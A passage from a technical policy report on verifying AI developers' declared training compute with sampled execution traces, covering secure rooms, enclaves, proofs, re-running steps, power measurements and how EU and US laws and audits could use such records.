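This method is harder to use during training, because an inserted layer that has no effect at first would start to change the output as soon as training adjusted its weights, unless the developer froze them. It would also use a lot of extra compute at frontier scale. If the 2 per cent slowdown carried over to training, it would have added about 617,000 chip-hours to Llama 3 405B's 30.84 million. *Phantom*, a more recent paper by Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, continues in this direction for finished models by adding layers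 that make a stolen model perform badly while authorised users get normal results.

### Keeping the trace whole

All of these changes affect what the auditor can calculate. The developer can instead keep the full trace and limit what leaves its control by using a secure room, a protected processor or a cryptographic proof. No one has established what any of these would cost for this job, but the size of the traces gives some idea of the work involved.

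In a secure room, the auditor works on the developer's premises, on a computer with no outside connection. The auditor brings or approves the analysis software, and the developer checks any notes before the notes leave the room. Sampling keeps the storage manageable. At 1 gigabyte per chip per step, traces of 100 steps from all 10,000 chips of a large run would take up 1,000 terabytes. Tracing only one chip from each of 16 pipeline stages would reduce this to 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a single disk. The main expense would probably be skilled staff and the time to agree on procedures.

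A secure room protects the files better than it protects the architecture. The main settings in the Mixtral 8×22B configuration file are fewer than ten numbers, which an auditor who saw them could memorize. The developer could reduce this risk by letting the software read the shapes and showing the auditor only the results, or rely on a confidentiality agreement.

A program could analyse the trace without anyone reading it if it ran in an enclave, a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents secret even from the computer's owner. Both sides would approve the program, the developer would load the encrypted trace, and only the program's answer would come out. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, which concerns protecting finished models while they run, explains that such an enclave can sign a statement identifying the code it is running. The auditor could use that statement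 to confirm that the developer had not swapped the approved program for another.

According to the same paper, enclaves disable debugging features, including traces and counters. A developer that trained a model inside one might therefore be unable to record a trace in the usual way. Recording the trace outside the enclave and analysing it inside would be simpler, but the enclave would then protect the file without showing that it was genuine.

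The calculation is small. If each of the 1,600 traces in the sample had as many GEMMs and attention operations as the GPT-3 job, the program would process about 69 million operators. Reading 1.6 terabytes at 1 gigabyte per second would take about 27 minutes, which is probably longer than the arithmetic would take. An enclave on an ordinary server processor should be able to do this without AI chips.

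Deciding which queries to allow is harder, because several totals that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose an auditor asked for the matrix FLOP of each pipeline stage of Llama 3 405B. The totals for the first stage and a middle stage would be in the ratio 7 to 8, the same as their layer counts. From that ratio and the 16 stages, the auditor could infer that the model has 126 layers. The two sides should therefore agree on the full list of queries in advance and run the disclosure test on all the answers together.

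With a cryptographic proof, the auditor does not need access to the trace. The developer first gives the auditor a short fingerprint of the trace, which prevents the developer from changing the trace later. The developer then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that shows that a calculation on the fingerprinted trace gives a certain total but reveals nothing else about the trace. The auditor's computer checks the proof.

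Such a proof would cover adding up the trace, which takes far less computation than the training. One step of the GPT-3 job has about 1.4 million GEMMs and attention operations across its 32 chips. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, the step takes about 7 × 10^16 FLOP, or 50 billion for each of these operations. Linking the proof to the fingerprint could take more computation than proving the sum, because the proof has to process the file as well. The developer could reduce this work by fingerprinting a short list of each operation's type and three dimensions. At four bytes per number, the list would take about 0.7 megabytes per chip per step, instead of up to several gigabytes. Anyone planning to use this method would need to time it on real traces first.

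A proof is also the least flexible of the three methods. In a secure room, an auditor who notices a strange operator in the trace can investigate it. An enclave can run a new program if both sides approve it. A proof establishes only the claim its designers built into it, and it would be just as valid if the trace were invented.

### An example with three outputs

Suppose a developer has trained a model with the same dimensions and batch sizes as Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100 chips. It declares 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the cloud provider confirms 30.84 million chip-hours. The two sides have agreed that only the total compute, the chip count and a pass or fail may leave the room. The audit could work as follows:

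1. The auditor picks 100 of the 1.15 million steps at random, and one chip from each of the 16 pipeline stages.
2. The software adds up the FLOP in each of the 1,600 traces. It multiplies each chip's figure by 1,024, the number of chips in its stage, and adds the stages together.
3. It multiplies the average step by the number of steps. With causal attention, the expected result is about 3.94 × 10^25 FLOP.
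4. It compares this with the declared total. The agreement allows a difference of 10 per cent.
5. It divides the result by the 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP that the chips could have performed at full speed. The answer, 36 per cent, has to lie between 30 and 45 per cent.
6. It checks that no operator ran faster than the chip's peak rate, that message sizes match their tensors, and that the messages fit the declared layout.

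The room then releases three results: 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, 16,384 chips and a pass. The auditor never sees the shapes, operator names or layout.

The tolerance has to allow for sampling error. With the standard error of 2.7 per cent calculated earlier, an honest developer would exceed the 10 per cent limit about once in 100 audits. A larger sample would reduce false alarms or allow a stricter limit.

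Even these three results can reveal the model's approximate size. If the developer has announced that it trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, anyone can divide the total by that number and by 6 to estimate the number of weights. A total rounded to 3.9 × 10^25 implies between 411 and 422 billion weights, slightly above the true figure because the total includes attention computation. Rounding to 4 × 10^25 instead would widen the range to between 374 and 481 billion. If the auditor only needs to know whether the run exceeded a legal threshold, a yes or no could leave the room instead of the total.

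Pass-or-fail results need limits too. A model's depth and width together take about 14 bits to specify, so 14 well-chosen yes-or-no questions could reveal both. Combining all the checks into one result prevents this, but the auditor then can't tell what caused a failure. The agreement would have to set out what happens next. For example, the auditor could first learn which check failed. If the developer could not explain the failure, one inspector could then see the relevant operators.

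## How would an auditor know that the trace is genuine and complete?

The company under audit produces the trace. A secure room, an enclave or a cryptographic proof would protect an invented trace just as well as a real one. The auditor needs evidence that the trace records work done on real chips, and that those chips did nothing else of importance.

Submitted traces can mislead an auditor in three ways. They can be false, listing operations that never ran or giving wrong durations. They can be true records of a different run, such as the run that produced last year's model or a small model trained for the audit. They can also be true but leave out some of the work, such as a few thousand steps, a group of chips or an entire second model.

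| Evidence | False trace | True trace of another run | Work left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of steps, with hashes committed in advance | Exposes later changes | Exposes later substitution | Missing steps only |
| Attested collection software | Strong, if the hardware is secure | Strong, if the statement gives the chip and time | Only on attested chips |
| Re-running from saved weights | Strong for the steps re-run | Strong, if the weights lead to the audited model | None |
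| Compute accounting | None | Weak | Good for large gaps on known chips |
| Power, telemetry and network measurements | Rough check of timing | Rough check of timing | Can flag undeclared training |

### Commit first, choose later

If a developer falsified the traces of 1 per cent of a run's steps, an auditor who opened 100 traces at random would have a 63 per cent chance of opening at least one false trace. Opening 300 would raise the chance to 95 per cent, even for a run as long as Llama 3 405B's 1.15 million steps, because the length of the run barely affects the odds. The auditor would still have to recognise the false trace, which requires one of the stronger tests described below.

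Random sampling works only if the developer can't predict which steps the auditor will pick and can't alter their traces after finding out. Hashes make such alterations detectable. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code. The developer sends the auditor a hash of each step's trace as soon as the step ends. If the auditor asks months later for the trace of step 412,306, the developer has to produce a file that matches the hash already sent.

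Keeping every full trace until then would be impractical, since a run on 10,000 chips could produce 3.5 million terabytes. The developer could instead keep the short list of operation types and dimensions suggested earlier for cryptographic proofs. This list takes about 0.7 megabytes per chip per step, or about 2,450 terabytes for all 10,000 chips over 350,000 steps. The developer would still have to trace every step, which would slow training by an unknown amount.

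*SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, uses a method that would reduce storage further. At the end of each epoch, the scientist combines the hashes of all the saved states into one hash, records it, and then keeps only the segments drawn for checking. A developer who did this daily with the short lists would need to store about 80 terabytes at a time during a 30-day run.

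Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that early checks during a run can show the party under audit how often the checker looks and where. Their paper, *Trusting What You Cannot See*, presents a system for checking fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. They recommend waiting until all the hashes have arrived before choosing what to check, if storage allows. An auditor who can't wait should pick uniformly at random, so that past choices don't help predict the next one.

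### Attested collection software

Even a trace that a developer committed to early could be invented. When software records the trace, attestation addresses this by having the hardware sign a statement that identifies the tracing program, as an enclave can for an analysis program. The statement should also include the chip's identity, the time and a random number that the auditor has just sent. The developer could not reuse an old recording, because it would not contain that number.

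The auditor needs a signed attestation covering all the software that can send work to the GPU, not only the tracing program. PyTorch's observer records the operators of the program it runs in, so work that another program sent to the same GPU would not appear in the trace.

Running the whole training job inside an enclave would give stronger protection, but it is far too slow with the enclaves that Jin and colleagues used. Training ViT-Large, a small image model, took 211 seconds inside an enclave and 7 seconds normally. Larger language models did not fit in the enclave's memory.

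Other proposals would build record-keeping into the hardware. In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues proposed one called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it, a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure would record training activity, counting each FLOP only once and identifying the training data by its hashes. An auditor could compare this count with the total FLOP of the operators in the trace. The same review classifies the proposal as still requiring research and development.

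*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, also considers chips that log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis. The paper argues that this method could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any it covers. But states would have to trust the chips' suppliers, and might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

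The paper also lists an unsolved problem that a Chakra trace might help with. Even trustworthy system software has access only to kernels and memory, so the auditor has to work out which workload they belong to, possibly despite attempts to obscure it. A framework-level trace would give the auditor a proposed explanation of each kernel to check against the hardware's log, which is easier than interpreting the log without one.

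### Re-running a segment

Rerunning a traced step gives the best evidence that it took place. The developer saves the weights and optimiser state before and after the step, and commits to their hashes. Later, a trusted cluster loads the earlier state, runs the same code on the same text and compares the result with the state saved after the step.

Ordinary replay tests only whether the operations could run in the stated time, while a re-run tests whether they lead from one saved state of the model to the next. If the trusted cluster also recorded a trace of the re-run, the auditor could compare it with the submitted trace, operation by operation. That traces could be used this way is an inference, since the papers on re-running compare weights instead.

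*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early and influential proposal for this whole approach. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a hashed snapshot of the weights in its memory, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. The developer would have to provide a training transcript that accounts for the snapshots, and checkers would re-run segments of it on a trusted cluster. Because the snapshots come from particular chips, a true transcript of a different run would not match them.

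An auditor can sample fewer chips when the hidden work is large. If an undeclared run used 1,000 of 10,000 chips, a random sample of 29 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it used 100 chips, the auditor would need to sample about 300. These figures assume that the chips' own records are reliable. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that snapshots by individual chips were one to five years away.

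Re-running a few segments does not guarantee that the whole transcript is genuine. A method called proof-of-learning relies on such checks, and *SciCheck* cites later work showing that a cheater can construct logs that pass them with less computation than honest training requires. Shavit had left open the problem of producing a transcript that nobody can fake. If an auditor is counting compute, a faked run that used little of it could appear to account for chip-hours that went to something else.

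#### What it costs

Jin and colleagues tested AFTune, a recent version of the method, on language models. AFTune divides fine-tuning into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. The cloud provider stores the data that enters and leaves each block and sends the customer hashes of that data. The customer later picks blocks at random, and an enclave recomputes them one at a time, so it never has to hold the full model. The customer does not see the weights at any point.

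| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal time for 2,048 samples | 63 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Extra training time | 18–36% | 11–28% |
| Storage | 131–201 GB | 179–304 GB |
| Time to check one block | 21–76 seconds | 30–122 seconds |

Larger blocks slow the training less but take longer to check. If a provider altered 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checked ten, the customer would have about a 65 per cent chance of detecting the change. Checking 44 would raise it to 99 per cent, and several enclaves could run these checks at the same time.

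These jobs lasted a minute or two, and a frontier run would need far more storage and extra computing time. A run on 15.6 trillion tokens has about 1.9 billion sequences of 8,192 tokens. Storing the data for all of them would take about 120,000 terabytes at the lowest storage figure for the 8-billion-parameter model. The smallest slowdown, 11 per cent, would add 792,000 chip-hours to a 30-day run on 10,000 chips.

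AFTune is also designed for a customer who worries that the provider did less work than it charged for, for example by skipping a quarter of the steps, whereas an auditor worries mainly that the developer did more work than it declared. Recomputing blocks can confirm the declared work, but it cannot rule out a second job on the same cluster.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a system that makes a small fingerprint of the weights before and after every update and signs it together with a hash of the training data. Each record also contains a hash of the one before, so removing a step breaks the chain. The system occasionally re-runs an update to check that the recorded training happened. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it added at most 19 per cent to the largest model's training time and at most 11 per cent to its memory use.

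Such a chain would give an auditor the number of steps, which a sample of traces cannot provide. The verifier also knows the starting weights, so a chain from those weights to the finished model would show whether the developer had built on an earlier model. The chain would not include abandoned runs. The practical version also assumes that the trainer cannot alter or imitate a disguised signing program on its own machines, which is a strong assumption when the trainer is a frontier AI company.

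Liu and Sharma thought zero-knowledge proofs of the training itself were too slow. They cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, one update of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 11 hours.

For a frontier run, checking a few whole steps looks more practical. At 41 per cent utilisation on 16,384 H100 chips, a 16-million-token step of Llama 3 405B takes about six seconds, or 26 chip-hours. Re-running 100 steps would take about 2,600 chip-hours, less than 0.01 per cent of the original run. A trusted cluster of 1,024 chips could finish in under three hours, not counting the time to load the saved states.

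By the memory figures given earlier, each of those states would take up to 6.5 terabytes, so saving two for each of 100 steps would take up to about 1,300 terabytes. The trusted cluster would also need the weights, code and text for the chosen steps, and it would have to be secure enough to satisfy both sides. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the tasks still to be done.

### Compute accounting

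A successful re-run doesn't show what else the chips did that month. Compute accounting addresses this by subtracting the chip-hours the developer can explain from the total available. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days (720 hours) provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared training runs account for 6.5 million, the developer still has to explain the other 0.7 million.

At a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40 per cent utilisation, the gap of 0.7 million chip-hours provides about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 21 trillion tokens. But the gap may also be due to lost time. If this cluster lost 10 per cent of its time, the most that Meta's figures allow for the Llama 3 run, it would lose 720,000 chip-hours, slightly more than the gap.

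The auditor therefore has to ask for evidence about the remainder. In this invented example, most of it turns out to have an explanation:

| Item | Chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 7,200,000 | Chip inventory and dates |
| Declared training runs | 6,500,000 | Traces, step counts and re-run segments |
| Failures, repairs and restarts | 400,000 | Fault logs and power records |
| Answering customers | 150,000 | Network and billing records |
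| Small experiments | 100,000 | Sampled traces |
| Unexplained | 50,000 | None |

The last 50,000 chip-hours equal 69 chips running all month. The auditor could conclude little from them, because the simulation errors described earlier could hide more than that. Baker and colleagues focus on thousands of chips used for several months, and note that sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

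Traces help with the largest deduction only after the auditor has tested them. Suppose the developer's traces show training at 30 per cent utilisation, but the same work could have run at 40 per cent. The declared runs would then have needed only 4.9 million of their 6.5 million chip-hours, leaving 1.6 million free for other work. To judge whether 30 per cent is believable, the auditor needs to estimate the best utilisation the job could reach on that cluster. Baker and colleagues list how to do this as an open research problem.

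Chips use real chip-hours when they recompute activations or repeat steps, so the auditor has to deduct those hours when accounting for the chips' time. But if the developer lists repeated steps under both the training run and failures, it will count the same time twice. Start times and chip identities in the traces would help prevent this.

Accounting works only for chips the auditor knows about. Perfect traces from 10,000 chips would give little assurance if the developer had another 5,000 elsewhere. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task, and a trace from a known cluster does not help with it. They point out that a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat needs only one way around it.

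### Measurements from outside the software

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses the security features of the chips themselves. Two use outside devices, with network taps between chips in one and sensors such as power meters in the other. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. The outside devices matter most for traces because they can produce a second record of the same run.

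Recent research covers several kinds of measurement. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses a current probe clamped around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. Rahman and Tajdari, cited earlier, read the GPU's built-in counters for quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates the power use of an entire facility. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed to hash the traffic entering and leaving a data centre.

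| Work | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip; 930 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with up to eight GPUs at a time | 98.2% accuracy in separating training from everything else |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulation only | At least 96% of training runs detected from five minutes of data, with 1% false alarms |
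| Cankaya and colleagues | Not built | No measurements |

The detection rates are for operators who behave normally. Operators who try to disguise training lower some of them.

#### One chip

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, along with 25 non-AI workloads. They tested the classifier on models it had not been trained on. Of the 930 recordings, 510 were of training, so labelling every one "training" would have been correct 55 per cent of the time. The most recognisable part of training was the optimiser's update of the weights, when the chip mostly moves data and draws less power.

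The researchers set up their jobs so that every training recording contained at least one complete update. A five-second recording of a six-second Llama 3 step could miss the update. Chips in a large cluster also spend time waiting for each other, which a test on one GPU can't reproduce. Longer recordings might capture a complete update, but only tests on a real cluster would show how serious a problem the waiting is.

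Rahman and Tajdari have broader evidence, because their tests included groups of data-centre GPUs working together. Their classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of non-training workloads. If 10,000 chips were all serving customers, it would flag about 306 of them at that rate, so an auditor would need repeated readings before accusing anyone. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so the method works against a data centre's owner only if the hardware prevents the owner from falsifying or inventing counter readings.

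#### A whole data centre

A power meter on the facility's supply cable avoids that problem, because the auditor can own and secure it. Kimpson and colleagues look for the rhythm of training, in which power rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange gradients, about once a second in their model. The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so they track it with a method from sonar that follows a changing frequency. In their simulations, two readings a second were enough.

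Their model has limits that matter for an audit. The main job uses 90 per cent of the peak power devoted to AI, and smaller jobs, including some training, share the rest. The detector classifies the main job as training or inference. A hidden run that used a tenth of the cluster all month would draw about as much power as the smaller jobs combined. If the run instead used the same 0.7 million chip-hours on all 10,000 chips over three days, it would be the main job, and the meter would be much more likely to detect it.

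The detector searches for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. The six-second Llama 3 step repeats about 0.17 times per second, which is below that range, although shorter cycles within the step might still show up. Other workloads with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, a month of five-minute windows would produce about 86 false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues combine a day's readings, which lowers the rate to 0.1 per cent per run.

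An auditor also learns little from detecting training when the developer has already declared a training run, though it would be informative during time the developer has declared as idle or spent on customers. A more useful test of a trace would be to compare its timing with the power record. If the trace gives a step time of six seconds, the power record for that date should show a pattern that repeats every six seconds, and this pattern should change when the batch size or the number of chips changes. None of these papers tests this comparison. It could expose a trace of a different run, but not a false trace with the right timing.

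#### Traffic in and out

Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would sit on the links between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash everything that passed and send the auditor only the hashes, while the developer kept the original data. When the auditor challenged a record, the developer would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, where checkers could re-run the computation that produced it. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record.

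The design doesn't use any processor that both sides would have to trust. Passive splitters in the optical fibre would let the developer see exactly what the auditor receives. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The device would not record messages between chips, so an auditor could not use it to check the collectives in a trace. It also would not stop an undeclared training run, but it is meant to make the results hard to take out unnoticed. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and the developer would have to explain a transfer of that size. Cankaya and colleagues plan to cover taps on the internal network in later work. Baker and colleagues still list as unsolved the problem of proving from internal traffic that a cluster ran only the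 declared workload.

Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to bypass both the chip-based and the device-based layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner because they need no new technology. Falsifying the traces of a frontier run would probably require help from several engineers, and an auditor could ask them about it. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of such programmes depends on how many people know about the deception and how loyal they are.

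## Which laws and audit arrangements could use traces today?

Laws in the European Union and the United States already impose duties that depend on how much compute was used to train a model. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none had an independent technical way to check them. A trace could help check those figures, but how useful it would be depends on what each law counts and how accurate the figure has to be.

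### What the EU counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. An H100 chip running at 41 per cent utilisation would take about 6.9 million hours to do that much computation.

In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission explained how to estimate total training compute. Developers may use any method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent and document their assumptions. The guidelines describe two common methods: multiplying chip-hours by peak rate and utilisation, and calculating the number of operations from the model's architecture. The annex on estimation does not mention execution traces or operator-level records, but the guidelines appear to permit developers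 to calculate the total from traces, since they allow any method.

Most frontier developers would not need that accuracy. A compute estimate based on the published chip-hours for Llama 3 405B was 10 to 24 per cent above Meta's own figure. The two estimates agree within the Commission's tolerance, and both are about four times the threshold. A more accurate count could change a model's legal status only if the rough estimate fell between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

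A bigger problem for an auditor is deciding which work to count in the total. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Work | Counts towards the EU total? | Where a trace would record it |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes | Yes | Training program |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | Program that generated the data |
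| Training earlier weights that the model builds on | Yes | Earlier training run |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | Not required | Training program, as repeated operators |
| Training reward models | Not required | A separate training run |
| Evaluating the model | Not required | Evaluation software |
| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | Not required | Separate runs |

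An auditor cannot distinguish these kinds of work using chip-hours alone. Full recomputation of activations, for example, increases the amount of arithmetic by a third, which is more than the 30 per cent tolerance. A developer who multiplied chip-hours by the chips' actual utilisation would include that extra work. An auditor with a trace could identify the repeated operators and subtract them. The annex does not specify whether to count steps that a developer repeats after a crash.

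Synthetic data can make a much larger difference. Suppose a model generates 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains once on the best ten. At 2 FLOP per weight for each generated token and 6 for each training token, generation takes 200 units of computation and training takes 60. The EU total includes both, so it is 260, and a trace of the training program alone would cover only 23 per cent of that computation.

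*Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's research centre, recommended a different rule, which would leave out the generation of synthetic data that a developer could reuse to train other models. If the answers in this example were reusable, their total would be 60 instead of 260. Even with a perfect trace, the auditor could be wrong by a factor of about four because of the definition used.

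Traces would avoid a weakness in the architecture method, which can omit the computation used for attention. The Commission allows developers of large dense models to estimate compute by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens and by 6. Because this formula leaves out attention, a footnote limits it to models with many more weights than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input context. Almost any model meets this condition. With a context of 131,072 tokens, a model needs many more than about 11,000 weights, and Llama 3 405B has 405 billion.

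The footnote should probably refer to the model's width instead. In a standard model, causal attention increases the matrix work by a fraction equal to sequence length / (12 × width), or 67 per cent for Llama 3 405B at 131,072 tokens. A developer that did most of its training on sequences that long could pass the footnote's test and still fall outside the 30 per cent tolerance. A total calculated from traces would include the attention operations.

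Number formats can also cause confusion. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. For its hardware formula, it explains how to average the peak rates of different chip types, but not how to handle a run that mixes 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic on the same chips. An auditor could work out the right average from the data types in a trace.

### What the Commission can ask for

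The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. It can request documents and information from developers under Article 91 of the AI Act. As Erben and colleagues point out, developers must already document the computational resources, training time and energy they used, and the design specifications of the model and its training process.

The Commission can already request much of the architectural information that a trace would reveal, which weakens one objection to giving it a trace. A developer could still object that a trace also reveals how efficiently its engineers run the model.

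Article 92 also lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate models. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office may do so when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the detailed rules for these evaluations entered into force on 10 August 2026.

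The European Commission can request access to a model through its programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The law firm CMS noted that the draft rules also covered model weights and the infrastructure hosting the model. A trace records how the developer trained the model, so a request for information under Article 91 seems a more natural way to ask for one than these powers of access.

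Such a request may come too late if the Commission makes it after training ends, because PyTorch does not record execution traces by default and the developer may have none to hand over. The Commission would have to ask for traces before or during the run, or persuade developers to keep sampled traces as part of their documentation.

A trace recorded during the main run also comes too late for the first notification. The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend treating the developer as knowing this when it commits resources to the main run, up to two weeks before training starts. At that point, the developer could provide only a generated trace or a recording of a short test.

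Erben and colleagues suggest checking declared totals by comparing estimates from different methods. They would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance, since honest hardware and architecture estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. A margin this wide would catch only very large errors. An auditor with a trace could reasonably ask for much closer agreement, because the trace replaces several assumptions with recorded sizes.

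They also recommend using the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the final figure, which lies closer to the smaller estimate. For estimates of 7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, while the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above it. A developer trying to stay below the threshold would therefore gain by understating either estimate. Sampled traces would give the Commission a reason to choose between the estimates instead of averaging them.

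Cloud providers' records are another source of evidence. Erben and colleagues consider using them technically feasible but legally harder, because about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers for data to support the totals they declare. This evidence is less independent if the developer and the cloud provider are closely linked or belong to the same company.

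The Commission intends to review its guidelines in light of practical experience. It could then, without a new law, recognise trace-based totals or recommend that developers near the threshold keep sampled traces.

### American laws

An executive order of October 2023 introduced a US federal reporting requirement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and several states have since passed their own laws.

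California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. Neither definition specifies how to calculate the total, sets an error margin or requires operator-level records.

Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million H100 hours at 41 per cent utilisation, more than twice the time Meta reported for Llama 3 405B. That model is therefore below the American threshold, though well above the European one. As in Europe, chip-hours should be enough to classify most models, and a trace would matter mainly for those near the threshold.

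The Californian definition also includes work that a trace of the main run would miss. For example, a developer could fine-tune an existing model until the combined total passed 10^26. A trace of the fine-tuning would not show where the starting weights came from, so the auditor would also need records of the earlier training.

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. An outside auditor can more easily ask how the developer reached its total than a regulator reading a form can. But a requirement to be audited does not by itself determine which technical records the auditor may see, so developers and auditors would have to agree on whether those records include traces.

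### Private audits and voluntary promises

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The evidence about compute becomes stronger at each level.

| Level | Evidence about compute | Can the audit find undisclosed training runs? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's statements about training | No | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Compute allocation records and samples of training logs | No | $1 million or more |
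| 3 | Detailed logs and compute accounting with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Large ones, if the accounting is adequate | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation and inspections at short notice | Even relatively small ones | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It calls the cost estimates very uncertain.

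Sampled traces would fit most naturally at the second level, where auditors are supposed to rely mainly on evidence they gather directly and already receive samples of training logs. A few traces would let auditors recalculate a declared total instead of only checking that the company's documents agree with each other. They still could not rule out undisclosed runs.

At the third level, the auditors try to account for all the company's compute, and traces could support the largest item in those accounts. An auditor might then conclude that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, estimates that this level could be ready by early 2027 if significant investment began soon after publication. The fourth level might follow in late 2027.

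The paper also warns against auditing the most visible system and treating it as representative of the whole company. A perfect trace of a flagship model's training could encourage that mistake. The auditor needs to know about internal models, versions made for particular customers and other large runs before deciding which traces to request.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept outside evaluators embedded in their companies. On 29 September, several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls and outside auditors. An embedded evaluator could choose which steps to trace during training, so the request would not come too late. However, we found no published contract or access terms that give evaluators under either arrangement a right to execution traces.

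Proposals for international agreements go further than these voluntary promises. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Five include reporting of compute use, four include cryptographic proof of training, and three include re-running declared workloads. A trace could support the reporting or help checkers compare a re-run with the original. It would not help with finding hidden chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls.

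### Cloud audits for export control

American export controls could create another use for compute records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes audits of how much compute cloud providers supply to each customer. These audits would matter if the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers the controls, allowed foreign cloud providers to buy American chips only if they limited how much compute they sold to certain customers.

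Cloud providers would collect allocation logs and billing records, calculate each customer's total FLOP, and check it against the chip-hours they had billed. They would report twice a year to the bureau or to accredited auditors. The audits could cover only customers in high-risk countries who use more than a certain number of chip-hours per quarter. If a provider could not measure utilisation, it could assume a standard figure or estimate total FLOP from power use.

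None of this was in force as of July 2026. The export rules did not directly regulate cloud access, although the bureau could restrict it through licence conditions. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau clearer authority. No system existed for accrediting outside auditors.

A trace would add little to an audit of this kind. The limit would apply to the compute a provider supplies, and the provider already knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. If a customer rented 5 million H100 hours, the compute used would be 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, or 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 25 per cent. A trace could reduce that uncertainty, but so could setting the limit in chip-hours. The provider also cannot easily record an execution trace, because PyTorch's observer runs inside the customer's program.

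Traces might help when a customer divides a job among several providers to stay below the limit. The proposal relies on providers sharing information. If one job ran across two providers at the same time, the process groups in one provider's trace would list ranks that it did not host. But a customer who trained with one provider in March and continued with another in April would leave no such sign.

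Traces would also do little to reveal a forbidden purpose, such as weapons development, because the operations would look the same whatever text the model learned from.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a 2026 indictment alleging that three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server manufacturer, conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to the paper, the scheme included non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial numbers, which stood in for equipment that had already left. A company under inspection that was prepared to build replica servers could also produce a false trace, so an auditor would need evidence from the hardware or the network too.

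### Who would pay?

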